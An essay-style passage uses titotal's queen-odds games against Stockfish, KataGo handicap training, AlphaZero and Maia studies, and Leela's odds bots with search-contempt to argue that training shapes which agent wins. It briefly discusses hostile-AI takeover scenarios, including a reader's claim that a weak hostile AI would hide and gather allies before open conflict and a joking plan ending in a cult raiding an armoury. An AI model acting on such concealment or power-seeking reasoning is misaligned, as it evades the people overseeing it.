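Several readers of titotal's post thought the games didn't test intelligence against resources. Stockfish's developers built it to play with a full set of pieces against opponents as good as itself, but titotal had it play without a queen against weaker opponents. The missing queen may therefore have hurt Stockfish far more than it would have hurt an equally strong player whose methods suited the situation.

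These replies amount to a third view of what decides a contest. Training strengthens the methods that do well against the opponents and from the positions it includes. A rating measures how well those methods do, usually under similar conditions. The same methods may work much better or much worse in a later contest with different opponents or positions. Counting resources doesn't avoid this problem, because the effect of a missing piece depends on how its owner plays without it.

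Kaufman's estimates of what handicaps are worth show roughly how misleading a rating can be. If an extra queen is worth about 900 rating points to an amateur rated 1100, titotal should have played like someone rated about 2000. Titotal's 90% score implies a lead of about 382 points, so Stockfish did only as well as a person rated about 2000 − 382 = 1618 would have done without a queen. This estimate is crude, but it is far below Stockfish's rating of 3549 in ordinary chess.

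Gwern, who writes the site gwern.net, concluded that such games give only a lower bound on what a very strong player could do with fewer pieces, so superior resources may offer less protection than the games suggest. Another reader had expected titotal to win about 1% of the games at queen odds, and felt cheated on learning that titotal had worked out a special strategy for those games. Stockfish couldn't do the same. If this flexibility helped titotal, people would need an even larger advantage in resources against a stronger, equally flexible AI.

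### Two explanations of Stockfish's failure

The commenter lc blamed Stockfish's assumption that its opponent will find the best replies. lc compared the engine to a hostile AI that won't send a laboratory the instructions for a dangerous device, because it assumes the staff are as clever as it is and will see what the device is for.

Another reader noticed the effect while practising endgames. When Stockfish is losing, its king often runs away from the action, because this delays checkmate for as long as possible against perfect play. But this makes the win much easier for a person who hardly knows how to force it, because the king no longer helps the defence.

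Gwern put more weight on Stockfish's lack of training for games it starts without a queen. The engine scores positions with a small neural network, and its developers tune both the network and the rest of the program for ordinary chess. As far as Gwern knew in 2023, no engine project spent much effort on such games. Their positions are out of distribution, meaning unlike those in the training data, so Stockfish's scores for them may be unreliable, while titotal had all the usual pieces and could play normally.

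One reader doubted that the positions were so unfamiliar, since players lose queens in ordinary games, programs that learn by self-play blunder constantly at first, and search examines many positions that a good player would never enter. Gwern answered that a strong engine would almost never lose its queen in the opening with all the other pieces still on the board, and that whatever a program had learned from its first, nearly random games would have faded after millions of better ones.

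Gwern called the starting position impossible, but the rules of chess do allow it. An enemy knight can capture the queen on its home square in four moves and go home in four more, while the other side moves a knight back and forth. But training depends on how often a position comes up, and this one would almost never come up, because nobody plays like that.

Each explanation suggests a different fix. If the problem is that the engine assumes perfect replies, it needs a model of human mistakes. lc suggested building one from the enormous collections of online games. The model would predict a person's next move from their rating, the time limit and the game so far, and the engine would use it to test its most promising moves. If the problem is that the positions are unfamiliar, the engine needs practice without a queen, which it could get by playing against itself.

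A later reviewer of the post guessed that the assumption of perfect replies mattered more than the unfamiliarity of the positions, because neural networks often handle new positions well. The odds networks that Leela Chess Zero's developers trained don't settle the question by themselves, because their training changed both factors at once.

Gwern also proposed a way to measure what a queen is worth when both players use the same method. Stockfish would play both sides, and the side without a queen would get more and more computing power until it broke even. The test would take few resources, and thousands of games would give a precise answer. But the answer would apply only to opponents that make the same kinds of mistakes as Stockfish. Another reader pointed out that if the experimenters also pitted a strong copy against a weak one, the result would depend on how they weakened it. A copy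 that searches fewer moves ahead finds strictly less than its opponent, whereas one that occasionally plays a random move searches just as far but sometimes gives a piece away.

### When a trap is the better move

Suppose a losing player has two moves. The safe move wins 10% of the time against this opponent. The trap wins 80% of the time if the opponent misses the right reply, and never if the opponent finds it. An engine that assumes perfect replies calculates a zero chance of winning with the trap, so it plays the safe move.

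If the opponent misses the reply with probability m, the trap wins with probability

0.8 × m

Against an opponent who misses the reply 40% of the time, the trap wins 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of the time, compared with 10% for the safe move. The trap is better whenever the opponent misses the reply more than one time in eight, since 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.1.

An engine that models its opponent accurately can still reject a good trap if it misjudges the resulting position. Suppose it correctly predicts that the opponent will miss the reply 40% of the time, but has so little experience of playing without a queen that it estimates a successful trap would win only 20% of the time instead of 80%. It will put the trap's chances at 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% and play safe. An engine that judged the position perfectly but assumed perfect replies would choose the same move. If an engine had both faults, fixing only one might therefore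 not change its move.

On the other hand, a player can set traps without knowing the opponent well. Suppose the opponent is either an amateur who misses the reply 40% of the time or a master who misses it 5% of the time. If a is the probability that the opponent is the amateur, the trap wins with probability

0.8 × (0.4a + 0.05(1 − a))

This is more than 10% whenever a is above about 21%, so the trap can be the better move even when the opponent is probably a master. Gwern thought that an engine trained against a mixture of opponents could learn to estimate their strength from the state of the game.

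Traps also work less often on opponents who have already fallen for them. One reader lost a rook to a much weaker player's bizarre opening and was sure the opening would never work again. If such an opponent misses the correct reply only 10% of the time afterwards, playing the trap wins 8% of the time and the safe move is better.

### Grandmasters who give up their queen

Some grandmasters have played long series of online games in which they gave away their queen on purpose. Players call this the Botez Gambit, after the chess player Alexandra Botez. *Bongcloud or Botez Arena Speedrun*, a post on Chess.com, mentions that the gambit inspired one such series by Hikaru Nakamura. According to readers of titotal's post, Nakamura reached an online rating of about 2500 this way. Another grandmaster, Aman Hambleton, reached 2100 by giving up his queen for a pawn on the third or fourth move of every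 game.

Hambleton complicated the position, defended stubbornly, refused to exchange pieces and relied on his opponents running short of time. With an extra queen, titotal did nearly the opposite, exchanging pieces and keeping the game simple.

Taken at face value, the ratings imply that a player rated 2100 should score about 99% against one rated 1200, titotal's rating in very fast games. Stockfish, playing without its queen, scored about 10% against titotal. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the ratings come from different websites, and because Hambleton got a pawn for his queen and usually drew out the enemy king, which could then no longer castle to safety.

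The clock may matter most, because an amateur with little time misses more replies, and so fast games favour anyone who sets traps. The reader who described Hambleton's games thought that an amateur rated 1800 with an extra queen might beat Hambleton if each player had 15 minutes. So we can't tell from the grandmasters' ratings how well they would have done under the conditions of titotal's games, but the ratings still show that an expert far weaker than Stockfish can win many games without a queen by choosing methods that suit the opponent and the clock.

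### A Go program that practises handicaps

The Go program KataGo is an intermediate case because its training covers handicap games but not human opponents. In a handicap game, the weaker player places extra stones on the board before play starts. *Updates and a New Run*, a post from the trading firm Jane Street, reported that KataGo had become popular online for its ability to play these games. According to Lantz's *go lives*, KataGo's creator and lead developer is David Wu, who posts as lightvector.

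Wu explained in a reply to titotal's post that some of KataGo's training games begin with handicap stones. In some games, one copy of the program also gets up to eight times as many playouts (continuations explored before choosing a move) as the other. Both copies have information about this difference. The stronger one learns to prefer positions in which the weaker one is likely to go wrong, and the weaker one learns to keep the game simple. The weaker copy plays as well as it can with less search and never plays badly on purpose, as lightvector pointed out in *KataGo new run*.

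Both copies use the same neural network, so if the stronger one discovers a trick that works too well, the weaker one soon learns to avoid it. Wu thinks this pushes KataGo towards general ways of using an advantage in computation. These also help somewhat against people, but KataGo learns nothing about mistakes common among people but rare in its own play.

As a result, Wu says, KataGo still plays too "honestly". He is fairly confident that professionals and top amateurs would do better than KataGo when giving more than six stones to much weaker players, although KataGo is stronger in normal games. He bases this on watching games and has no hard data. To build a program that excelled at giving people large handicaps, he would start with a model of human play learned from the millions of games online.

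If Wu is right, training on handicap positions isn't enough. Unlike Stockfish, KataGo was trained on them, but it still lacks a human teacher's knowledge of what beginners find difficult.

### Ability as a collection of tools

The economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, makes a related claim about ability in general. Responding to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he described intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. Brains and computers do these tasks by combining many modules that each handle part of the work. A system that does well on a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, so there is no single place to improve its intelligence.

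Hanson compared the idea of one project inventing superintelligence to how someone in the year 1000 might have pictured industry. Told that industry was coming and that it involved iron and coal, that person might have imagined a blacksmith forging it as a single object and waving it about in the town square. Industry actually took thousands of inventions and is spread over thousands of places.

If ability is a collection of this kind, an agent can have a high average and still lack a tool. An agent that scores 9 out of 10 on nine tasks and 1 on the tenth averages 8.2, but it will lose to an agent that scores 5 on everything if the contest depends on the tenth task. Which tools an agent has, and how good each one is, depends on what its training rewarded.

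Hanson himself instead concluded that a single small project couldn't improve so many modules fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. This claim is about how quickly an AI could become strong, and someone who thinks an AI's methods depend on its training can reject it.

Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human examples, was evidence against Hanson's position, because a simple design had replaced much specialized knowledge. Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as methods for sorting lists, and AlphaGo Zero had added one more. According to AI Impacts, Hanson would be more impressed by single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or by evidence of important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates.

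One reader of that exchange pointed out that people never evolved separate modules for physics or chemistry, but can do both. Another answered that a toolbox has no special tool for building wardrobes either, but a carpenter can build almost anything by combining tools that each do a narrow job. On this account, a very general agent can still have gaps where a task needs a tool it lacks.

Hanson also thought in 2014 that software might take centuries to rival human abilities, an estimate that now looks far too slow. Large language models are evidence against the strongest form of his view, since one broad training process has made single systems skilled at many tasks. But an agent can learn to use many tools through a single training process and still learn some much better than others.

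### Whether a general agent would change its methods

In his argument about efficiency, Yudkowsky says that a sufficiently general agent would notice if its methods were failing, which Stockfish can't do. One of titotal's readers reasoned similarly about a hostile AI with few resources. A person in its place would hide and find allies before any open conflict, the reader argued, so in a story where the AI attacks at once, it is using a worse strategy than a human would choose.

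This is a serious objection, and it limits what anyone can infer from Stockfish about more general systems. The best reply is that an agent needs evidence to discover that its methods don't fit, and those methods affect what evidence it gets. Suppose the player in the earlier example can reason perfectly well about opponents, but its training has left it 90% sure that it is facing the master. It will estimate the trap's chances at

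0.8 × (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 7%

and choose the safe move, which wins 10% of the time. If the player saw the opponent miss one reply of this kind, the probability of an amateur would rise from 10% to 0.04 / 0.085, or about 47%. The trap would then win about 17% of the time and be the better choice. But a player who always chooses the safe move never gives the opponent that test.

A general agent could use other evidence, such as the opponent's rating or ordinary blunders, so it might correct its mistake within a few moves. It could also set a trap partly to learn about the opponent. How much this helps depends on whether the agent learns enough before it has lost.

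One reader of titotal's post, who had little martial arts training, described beating a karate instructor who had twice been national champion. The instructor had expected sensible moves and didn't get them, but adapted afterwards, and the reader doubted that the same approach would work again. This is only an anecdote, and another reader suspected that the opponents were less well trained than they seemed. But it illustrates how an expert who is able to learn can still lose the first time.

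The objection is therefore strongest for long contests, in which an agent can try several methods and recover from failures, and weaker when a single early mistake decides the outcome. An AI could also rehearse beforehand, but rehearsal would help only if the AI could foresee or simulate the situation well enough. We need experiments to find out how readily today's language models change their methods.

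### Whether the distinction is empty

A critic could also say that choosing good methods is part of being strong. On that view, Stockfish was weak at chess without a queen, so the stronger player won, and the appeal to training adds nothing to the explanation.

If strength is defined this way, "the stronger player wins" is true by definition and predicts nothing. Before a contest, forecasters know only how the agents have done in other contests. Let S(A, O, P) be the average score of agent A against opponents O from starting positions P. A rating estimates strength from one choice of O and P. Supporters of the third view claim that agents may rank in a different order under other choices, and that knowing how the agents trained helps predict when this will happen.

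In the cases that titotal's readers discussed, the ranking of agents seems to change with the opponent and the starting position. Stockfish and KataGo beat every human in ordinary games, with rare exceptions, but human experts seem to be better at winning from far behind against weaker people. If the same agents came out on top against every kind of opponent and from every position, both claims would be false, and a rating would be enough to predict who wins.

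During the discussion in 2023, lc predicted that an engine designed around human mistakes would be far better at odds games than any engine then available. The ratings of existing engines alone would have given no reason to expect this. A later reviewer thought titotal's conclusion was wrong but still valued the post because lc's forecast had come true.

The third view predicts nothing if its supporters use it only after the event, because they can always say that a strong AI lost because its methods didn't fit, or won because they did. To make a prediction, they have to say in advance which feature of the training will matter and which side it will favour. This is fairly easy in chess, where anyone can see that one side is missing a queen. It is much harder for a conflict between people and an AI, because nobody knows what the starting position would be or what the AI would have practised.

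They also have to estimate how large the effect will be. In November 2020 the engine Komodo beat Nakamura despite starting two pawns down, according to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*. That handicap was too small to cancel the engine's advantage over one of the world's best players, but a missing queen was enough for an amateur to beat Stockfish.

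## Does the training or the task shape the method?

Training might shape a weak agent's methods but stop mattering once the agent is strong. If the task determines the best method, agents should converge on it as they improve, whatever data they learned from. If training determines the method, equally strong agents with different training should keep using different methods. Go and chess allow a fairly direct test, because engineers can train the same kind of network in several ways and compare the moves each version chooses.

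### One network design, two kinds of training

The cleanest early test is Silver and colleagues' 2017 comparison of AlphaGo Zero with a version trained to copy human players. The imitator learned from amateurs' games on KGS, an online Go server. Both networks had the same architecture (layers and connections).

Silver and colleagues then tested both networks on professional games that neither had seen in training. The imitator's first choice matched the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. But when each network was combined with search in a full program, the self-taught program beat the imitator within its first 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues said this suggested that AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught program, might be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play".

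The self-taught network also forecast the winners of the professional games more accurately, with an average squared error of 0.177 against the imitator's 0.207 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that difference may come from the imitator's training, which put little weight on forecasting results.

The gap in predicting moves is only 5.3 percentage points, though. A Go position often has 200 or more legal moves, so random play would match the professional's move about once in 200 positions. A network that had never seen a human game matched it about half the time. A second self-taught network, trained for 40 days instead of three, was slightly closer to human play, matching 51.3% of the moves. It was also about twice as deep, so we can't tell whether the extra training or the extra size made the difference.

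The imitator also learned from amateurs. A network that had copied professionals might have played better, so the experiment doesn't show how well a network can play by imitation alone.

AlphaGo Zero's most famous results are less useful as tests of training, because its network design was also newer than that of AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 after three days of training. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, credited its strength to its being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". But when Silver and colleagues trained old and new designs on the same self-play games, two design changes added about 600 Elo points each.

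The larger AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 win over AlphaGo Master is a better comparison, because Master had the same network design and learned by the same kind of self-play. Unlike Zero, Master started from human games and used some hand-picked information about the board. It had already beaten top professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human games hadn't kept it from becoming superhuman, though it may have lowered the level it finally reached.

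### What self-play rediscovered

AlphaGo Zero never saw a human game, yet it learned many of the methods people use in Go, which suggests that those methods are more than a tradition. Go players study standard sequences of moves in the corners, called joseki, and Silver and colleagues show five common ones that appeared during self-play. The program also learned general ideas, such as when a group of stones is safe from capture and when a player can safely ignore a threat. After three hours of training it captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. By 19 hours its play showed the basics of influence and territory.

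After 47 hours of training, the corner sequence AlphaGo Zero played most often was one that professionals also use, but it later preferred a variation that nobody had known.

AlphaGo Zero also learned Go in a different order from people. A ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture stones that can escape only one step at a time, sometimes across the whole board. Ladders are among the first things people learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training. This may be because a person can see that the pattern repeats and skip to the end, while a program without that shortcut has to follow a very long sequence of moves.

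The rediscovered sequences are good evidence that the task constrains the method. The new variations are harder to interpret. If they are better than the human ones, the task may still have a single best method that people hadn't found. If they are only as good, something other than the task must explain why the AI's variations differ from people's.

### When several methods are equally good

In chess, researchers can separate these possibilities by repeating the same training and checking whether the result changes. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) did this in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* with AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained on chess by self-play alone.

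Much of what AlphaZero learned was familiar to human players. McGrath and colleagues estimated how much each type of piece contributed to the network's forecast of the result, and during training these values settled close to the ones in chess manuals. They could also detect many human concepts, such as whether a player can capture the enemy queen, by applying a simple formula to the network's internal activity. However, while AlphaZero's internal representation of threats at first grew more similar to the one in Stockfish's hand-written formulas, it became less similar as the program grew stronger.

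The four training runs produced different preferences in one opening. After the first moves of the Ruy Lopez, Black has two replies that many experts now consider equally good: the Berlin Defence, which attacks a pawn with a knight, and a pawn move that challenges White's bishop. In two runs the network gave the Berlin Defence a probability of 92.8% and 88.9%, and in the other two it gave the pawn move 89.2% and 85.8%. The runs used the same rules, network design and training procedure, and differed only in their random starting point.

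Self-play seems to find the better option reliably when one is clearly better, as with the value of a queen. When two options are about equally good, an accident early in training can decide which one the agent adopts, and the agent may then play it almost every time. Even two runs of the same program can differ in this way, so a difference in method between two agents is weak evidence that they learned from different data.

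The route to mastery also differed from the human one. McGrath and colleagues measured how widely players spread their choice of first move, using entropy. If the entropy is H bits, the choice is as varied as one among

2^H

equally likely moves. AlphaZero started at 4.32 bits, equivalent to all 20 legal first moves, and narrowed to 2.86 bits, or about 7 moves. In human games recorded between 1400 and 1800 the figure was only 0.33 bits, or about 1.3 moves, because nearly everyone began by advancing the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the 20th century, top players had widened their choice to 1.87 bits, or about 3.7 moves. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the human records pool the games of many fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's include those it played as a beginner.

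### Chess ideas missing from human games

Opening preferences are easy to count, but a method also includes plans and the reasons for them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract such ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to people (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

They started from positions in which two late versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. In each, AlphaZero's search favours one line of play and rejects others. The network's internal activity at each step of a line is a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues looked for another list, v, that scores the chosen line at least as high as the rejected ones at every step t:

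v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

z⁺ comes from the chosen line and z⁻ from a rejected one, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Among the lists v that satisfied all these conditions, the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero. Each v chosen this way is a candidate for a concept that AlphaZero's plan increases and the alternatives don't. Reversing the inequality picks out plans that avoid something.

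Schut and colleagues tested which candidate concepts another player could learn. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating it. They trained this earlier version on some of the positions and tested it on others. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

They then checked for novelty by trying to rebuild each remaining v from patterns in AlphaZero's own games, and then from those in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of candidates survived both steps. The novelty test shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than a sample of human games, which is weaker than showing that no person had ever thought of it.

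In one puzzle that illustrates a surviving concept, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further up the board, which prompted its opponent to advance a pawn beside the king, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour, which looks like a waste of time, weakens the king's position enough for AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose.

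Four grandmasters took part in the experiment: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) thank them in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the work. Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The published scores are anonymous.

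| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The grandmasters' overall success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If studying had no effect and each of the ten changes was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, there would be at least eight rises about one time in 18. That is suggestive but not conclusive, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. There was no comparison group, and the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero.

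Still, if the improvement is real, these players were already able to use the ideas and had missed them because of what they had learned to look for. The third view predicts this kind of difference. Some habits were hard to change, and even after studying, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another.

Schut and colleagues suggest several reasons why AlphaZero and people play differently. Like other engines, AlphaZero assumes strong replies, while people often play for mistakes. People are taught opening rules, such as bringing the king to safety early, and these rules affect which ideas they consider. People also tire, so when they are winning they often simplify the position to finish quickly, whereas AlphaZero's training didn't penalize slow wins.

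The last reason is hard to assign to either training or task. Unlike AlphaZero, a person in a tournament has to win before running out of time and energy. Some human methods that look inefficient may therefore be good solutions to a slightly different problem.

A model that predicts human chess moves provides some evidence that time matters. The model, described in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026), receives information about the clock. Overall, its predictions were 1.34 percentage points more accurate than those of the best earlier system. The gain was 4.92 points when players were almost out of time, and scrambling the clock information removed 4.3 of those points.

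### Measuring human-likeness separately from strength

The Maia project measures how human a chess program's method is by giving it a position from a real game between people and checking whether it picks the move that the person played. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested programs this way on about 500,000 positions from each of nine groups of players, with ratings from 1100 to 1999 on Lichess. The researchers left out opening moves, which players often memorize, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

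Weakening the chess engine Stockfish made it play worse without making it play more like a person. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg made 15 versions of it, each with a different limit on how far ahead it could look. According to Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020), the weakened versions matched only about 35–40% of human moves. Even the version that looked one move ahead predicted the moves of players rated 1900 better than those of players rated 1100. The strongest Stockfish was the best predictor for players of almost every level.

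Maia uses the same kind of network as Leela Chess Zero, but it learned from human games and doesn't search. Its nine versions, one for each rating group, matched between 46% and just over 52% of the human players' moves. No version of Stockfish or Leela matched more than 46% for any group. Leela is a much stronger player than Maia but plays less like people, the same pattern as in the AlphaGo Zero comparison.

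The two measurements are separate but related. Every program predicts good moves more easily than bad ones, so an engine gets some matches just by playing well. Predicting mistakes is a harder test. When people made terrible blunders, Maia predicted the exact blunder about a quarter of the time, which would be impossible if weak players were just strong players who sometimes moved at random. Each version of Maia was also best at predicting players near the level it was trained on. Players rated 1100 therefore have their own method, and Maia is the kind of model that lc and Wu wanted to use to build engines for handicap games.

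Copying a group doesn't limit a program to the group's strength either. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that every Maia plays above the level of the people it learned from. Each Maia picks the move that such players would most often make, so individual players' mistakes tend to cancel out.

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained one network design on two kinds of games. Training on human games produced Maia-3, which matched 57.1% of human moves on a test where its predecessor, Maia-2, matched 52.0%. When trained on an engine's self-play games, the same design made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger, and Leela went on to beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments. The design can evidently learn either method, and the training data determined which one it learned.

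An agent may even have information that its method doesn't use. Maia-2 predicts what a chess player with a given rating would do. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected positions in which it blundered when set to a low rating but found the best move when set to a high one. Simple detectors applied to its internal activity in these positions identified 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, with about 96% accuracy, and this accuracy hardly changed with the rating.

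Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the final layer, which turns this internal activity into a choice of move. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. These figures don't measure Maia-2's general strength, because the researchers selected positions it could already solve at a high setting and trained a separate final layer for each concept. But in those positions, Maia-2 still had the knowledge behind strong moves when it played weak ones, so an observer who judged it by its moves alone would have underestimated it.

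### Whether better methods look stupid or elegant

People who discuss AI risk disagree about what a superhuman method would look like to humans. Yudkowsky uses an air conditioner as an example of methods too advanced for people to recognize as successful. Others expect methods that people could understand but would dismiss as stupid.

One view rests mainly on the early chess engines, which valued the pieces roughly as people had since the 18th century and discovered no new openings, but still won, often with ugly moves. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, said that computers play the move they rate best even if it looks absurd. On this view, if some impressive technology allowed a small group to take over the world, people would already be trying to build it, so an AI's advantage would lie in plans that nobody takes seriously. One deliberately silly example begins with phone calls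 offering free mayonnaise and ends with a cult breaking into a Mexican armoury.

This argument may explain why people haven't tried plans that look stupid, but it doesn't explain why any of those plans would work, and most plans that look bad are bad. As Yudkowsky's example suggests, people may also have failed to carry out an impressive plan because they weren't capable of it.

Critics also say that early chess engines played ugly moves because of their limitations, and won anyway because people couldn't calculate as far. AlphaZero's games strike many players as beautiful, and today's ordinary engines no longer make moves that look dumb. The critics expect superior play to tend towards elegance. They would expect an AI that beat people the way early engines did to use unremarkable strategies and make almost no mistakes in carrying them out.

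Speedruns, in which people try to finish a video game as fast as possible, are a counterexample. The best ones can look insane to a casual player because they exploit faults in the game's code. However, the first speedruns of a game usually look like very good ordinary play with a few strange moves added. Finding the stranger tricks takes many attempts on an exact copy of the game. An agent that could practice only in a rough simulation would struggle to find them, and might do better with robust plans that look more sensible.

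Endgame tables are a more extreme case. For every chess position with only a few pieces left, a table stores the result of perfect play and the moves that lead to it. A computer builds the table by working backwards from the end of the game. In one position with a rook and a knight against two knights, the winning side needs 262 moves to force checkmate. By one account, a grandmaster understands these moves no better than someone who learned chess yesterday. Few people would call these perfect moves elegant, because no visible plan connects them.

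The cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths argues that much of what we regard as intelligence is a response to limits on our time, computation and ability to communicate. People set subgoals because they can't plan all the way to the end. With enough computation, an agent could skip the subgoals and choose the moves that lead to the final goal. Griffiths thinks this is why some AI moves in Go seemed alien to experts, who looked for a purpose behind moves that the program had chosen for a small expected advantage much later.

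Rubik's Cube is his other example. A computer search showed that the cube can always be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions have little structure that a person could learn. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves. They work in stages, such as completing one side first, and rely on dozens or hundreds of memorized sequences.

On Griffiths's account, how strange a method looks should depend on how much computation the agent has relative to the size of the problem. An endgame table covers every position in its problem, so it needs no general ideas. AlphaZero can't look ahead to the end of most chess games, so it has to rely on general patterns, and people can learn at least some of them. An AI acting in the world would face a far larger problem than chess, so it would probably need subgoals, as people do, though its subgoals might be larger or less familiar than ours.

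Whether a method looks stupid or elegant can also depend on when someone judges it. The grandmaster who had passed over AlphaZero's bishop detour called it "clever" after seeing the analysis, and described a pawn advance from the same concept as "not natural".

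## Does different training change who wins? Evidence from handicap chess

In 2023, the year titotal played Stockfish, volunteers began adapting the engine Leela Chess Zero for handicap games. They changed the engine's method but not the rules or the other pieces, so their results show how much method can matter when one side starts far behind. Kaufman, the grandmaster whose handicap estimates titotal quotes, tunes the adapted programs and runs them on his home computers. In December 2025 he reported in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the programs had played more than a million games on Lichess.

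### From contempt to odds training

Leela's neural network forecasts the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) describes a setting, introduced in July 2023, that uses these forecasts to play for a win against weaker opponents. Chess programmers call this setting contempt because it makes an engine play as if its opponent were weaker. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler* that a user can, for example, tell Leela that its opponent is rated 400 points lower, and Leela will sharpen its play to suit the difference.

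The separate forecasts help because moves with the same expected score can have different chances of winning, drawing and losing. Suppose that, against an equal opponent, one move always leads to a draw, and another wins half the time and loses half the time. Both have an expected score of one half. A weaker opponent can still hold the draw after the first move but will lose more often after the second, so the second move becomes the better one.

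Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) describes the first odds program, which combined contempt with an ordinary network that had no odds training. Its settings assumed a rating of 2800 for the human and 3300 for Leela. The developers estimated that it would perform at about 2600 in 5+3 games (five minutes per player plus three seconds per move). Players call games with about one minute per player bullet, three to five minutes blitz, ten minutes or more rapid, and about an hour or more classical. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* (2024) reports that in February 2024 the developers added a program that gave rook odds.

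Later that year the volunteers started training networks for odds. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how they trained an existing Leela network further on knight-odds games. In these games, the program with contempt played an engine that imitated strong human players. Later networks needed 100,000 to 500,000 games each, according to Kaufman, whereas training from scratch would have taken millions. The human-like opponents included versions of Maia.

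In these games the two sides never swap colours. The network therefore learns to play from behind as one colour and like a person as the other, as the volunteer Kolby Mcgowan explained in Kaufman's discussion. When the engine looks ahead, it can predict the replies people would make and look for moves they would miss. A network trained to give odds as White can't simply do the same as Black, so the developers had to write a special version of the program that swaps the colours before the position reaches the network, according to Leela Chess Zero.

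### How search-contempt works

A network that expects human mistakes still has to work with a search that looks for the best replies. Ordinary search in Leela consists of thousands of visits. On each visit the program follows one line of play from the current position to a new one, has the network evaluate it, and adds the result to the averages for the moves along the way. At every position it follows the move with the highest value of

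Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average result so far for the player making it. P is the probability the network gave the move in advance, n is the number of visits to that move, N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and c is a constant. The search starts with the moves that have high P and gradually shifts towards those with the best results. It chooses moves for both players this way, so a long search ends up evaluating each move against strong replies.

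Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, changed the rule for the opponent only:

1. The search explores the opponent's replies to a move in the ordinary way until it has made a set number of visits to that position.
2. It then records how it has divided those visits among the replies.
3. On every later visit it picks a reply at random in the same proportions, however good or bad the replies turn out to be.
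4. It goes on searching the engine's own moves in the ordinary way.

The probability of each reply after the freeze is therefore the number of visits it had received by then, divided by the limit.

Suppose the limit is 40, and the engine is considering a trap. By the 40th visit, the search has tried a natural capture 30 times and the correct quiet reply 10 times. The engine wins 60% of the time after the capture and 2% of the time after the quiet reply. With the proportions frozen, the search values the trap at about

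0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 2% = 45.5%

An ordinary search would find that the quiet reply is better for the opponent and keep exploring it. If 95% of the visits eventually went to that reply, the trap's value would fall to 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 2%, or about 5%. An engine with a safe alternative that wins 10% of the time would set the trap in the first case but not in the second. Search-contempt lets the engine search its own moves at length without assuming that the opponent sees everything the search finds.

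Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against a fixed opponent. A node is a position that the program examines.

| Nodes searched per move | Wins with standard search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

More search makes an engine stronger in ordinary chess, but in handicap chess it helped standard search only up to a point and then made it worse. With a few hundred nodes, the search still relied heavily on the replies that the network expected. With 20,000, it could find the answers to its own traps, and its play became more like a normal engine's, which is weaker at odds. In Kaufman's discussion, Mcgowan said that the search "eventually refutes itself". Before search-contempt, the volunteers therefore limited the engine to about 800 nodes a move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000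 at knight odds.

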